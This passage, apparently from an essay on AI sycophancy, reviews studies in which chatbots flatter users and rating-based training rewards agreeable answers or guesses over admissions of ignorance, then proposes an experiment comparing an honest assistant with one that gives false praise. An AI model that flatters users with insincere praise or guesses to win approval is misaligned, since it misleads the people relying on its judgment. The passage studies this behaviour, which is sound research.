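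Many of the agreeable answers were not false statements. Whether the expectant father was in the wrong is a moral question that a Reddit vote does not settle. GPT-4o had also defended him without special instructions, so its verdict may have been a mistake rather than a lie, if it was wrong at all. In the live chats, the flattering AI encouraged users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. An AI that does this can badly mislead someone without saying anything untrue, but it can also simply be supportive. People often welcome being told that their feelings are understandable, and it is often true, so high ratings for such answers are not evidence that people like being lied to.

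The difference between the answers people rate highly and the answers they say they want matters in practice because companies use ratings to train their chatbots, and so could give users answers they never wanted. Cheng and colleagues warn that this training rewards sycophancy, because people rate agreeable answers highly. Nahar and colleagues describe a similar danger with refusals. If people consistently rate a guess above an admission of ignorance, training will teach the model to guess.

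Stated wishes should not automatically overrule ratings, because people can be wrong about what they will like. Someone might ask for frank criticism, for example, and find that it makes them feel worse without improving their writing. Ratings also pick up real faults in honest assistants, such as rudeness or pointless disagreement, which a survey about values would miss. If people stop using an assistant because of these faults, its honesty won't help them.

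It is still unclear how much approval an assistant loses by being honest, because the honest versions in these experiments were usually disagreeable in some other way. One had to condemn users regardless of the facts, another was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, and the refusals were curt. The friendly criticism in the Reddit experiment is the best available hint that the loss could be small.

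### Letting users choose the policy

A better test would tell people how each assistant behaves and then let them choose one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a procedure that researchers could adapt. After talking with either a standard or a more sycophantic chatbot, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew that chatbots might differ in style and that the choice would take effect for a random 1% of participants. Even a small chance that the choice will take effect gives people more reason to answer carefully than a rating does.

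Participants did not know that the chatbots differed in sycophancy, so they chose based only on their experience with them. Asking for a different chatbot changed both the underlying model and its instructions, so a participant might have switched because of the model's general style rather than the flattery.

In an adapted version, participants could submit a short piece of their own writing and receive comments from two equally warm assistants built on the same model. One would always give its real opinion tactfully, and the other would sometimes praise work it had judged to be weak. Each assistant would record a private assessment before replying, so that the researchers could tell false praise from a generous opinion.

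Half of the participants would then choose an assistant for their next piece of writing without further information. The other half would first read a description of the two assistants' policies. They could be told that one assistant always gives users its actual assessment of their work, as considerately as it can, while the other may give a more favourable one if the actual assessment seems likely to upset them. The description should avoid the word "lie", which would push people towards the answer that sounds respectable. If 60% of the uninformed group and 45% of the informed group chose the flattering assistant, about 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

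Participants in a third group could rate both assistants, read the description and then rate them again. This would test the explanation that flattered users in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had high moral trust in the AI only because they thought it sincere. If that is right, participants' ratings of the flattering assistant's truthfulness should fall once they know the policy. Their ratings of its warmth might fall much less, since the description also reveals a kind motive.

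It would also be worth offering an assistant that is frank about work the user can still change and encouraging about finished work. Based on Levine's research on human liars, many people might prefer this to either of the others.

Describing the assistant as a flatterer makes its praise less valuable, as it did for the cook who had read that Mary praises everything, so some people may reject it even if they don't object to kind lies. The researchers could ask participants to explain their choice, or have them choose in advance for a session several weeks away, when the policy would no longer be fresh in their minds. People who still chose flattery for that later session would come closer than anyone in the existing studies to agreeing in advance to a kind lie from a machine.
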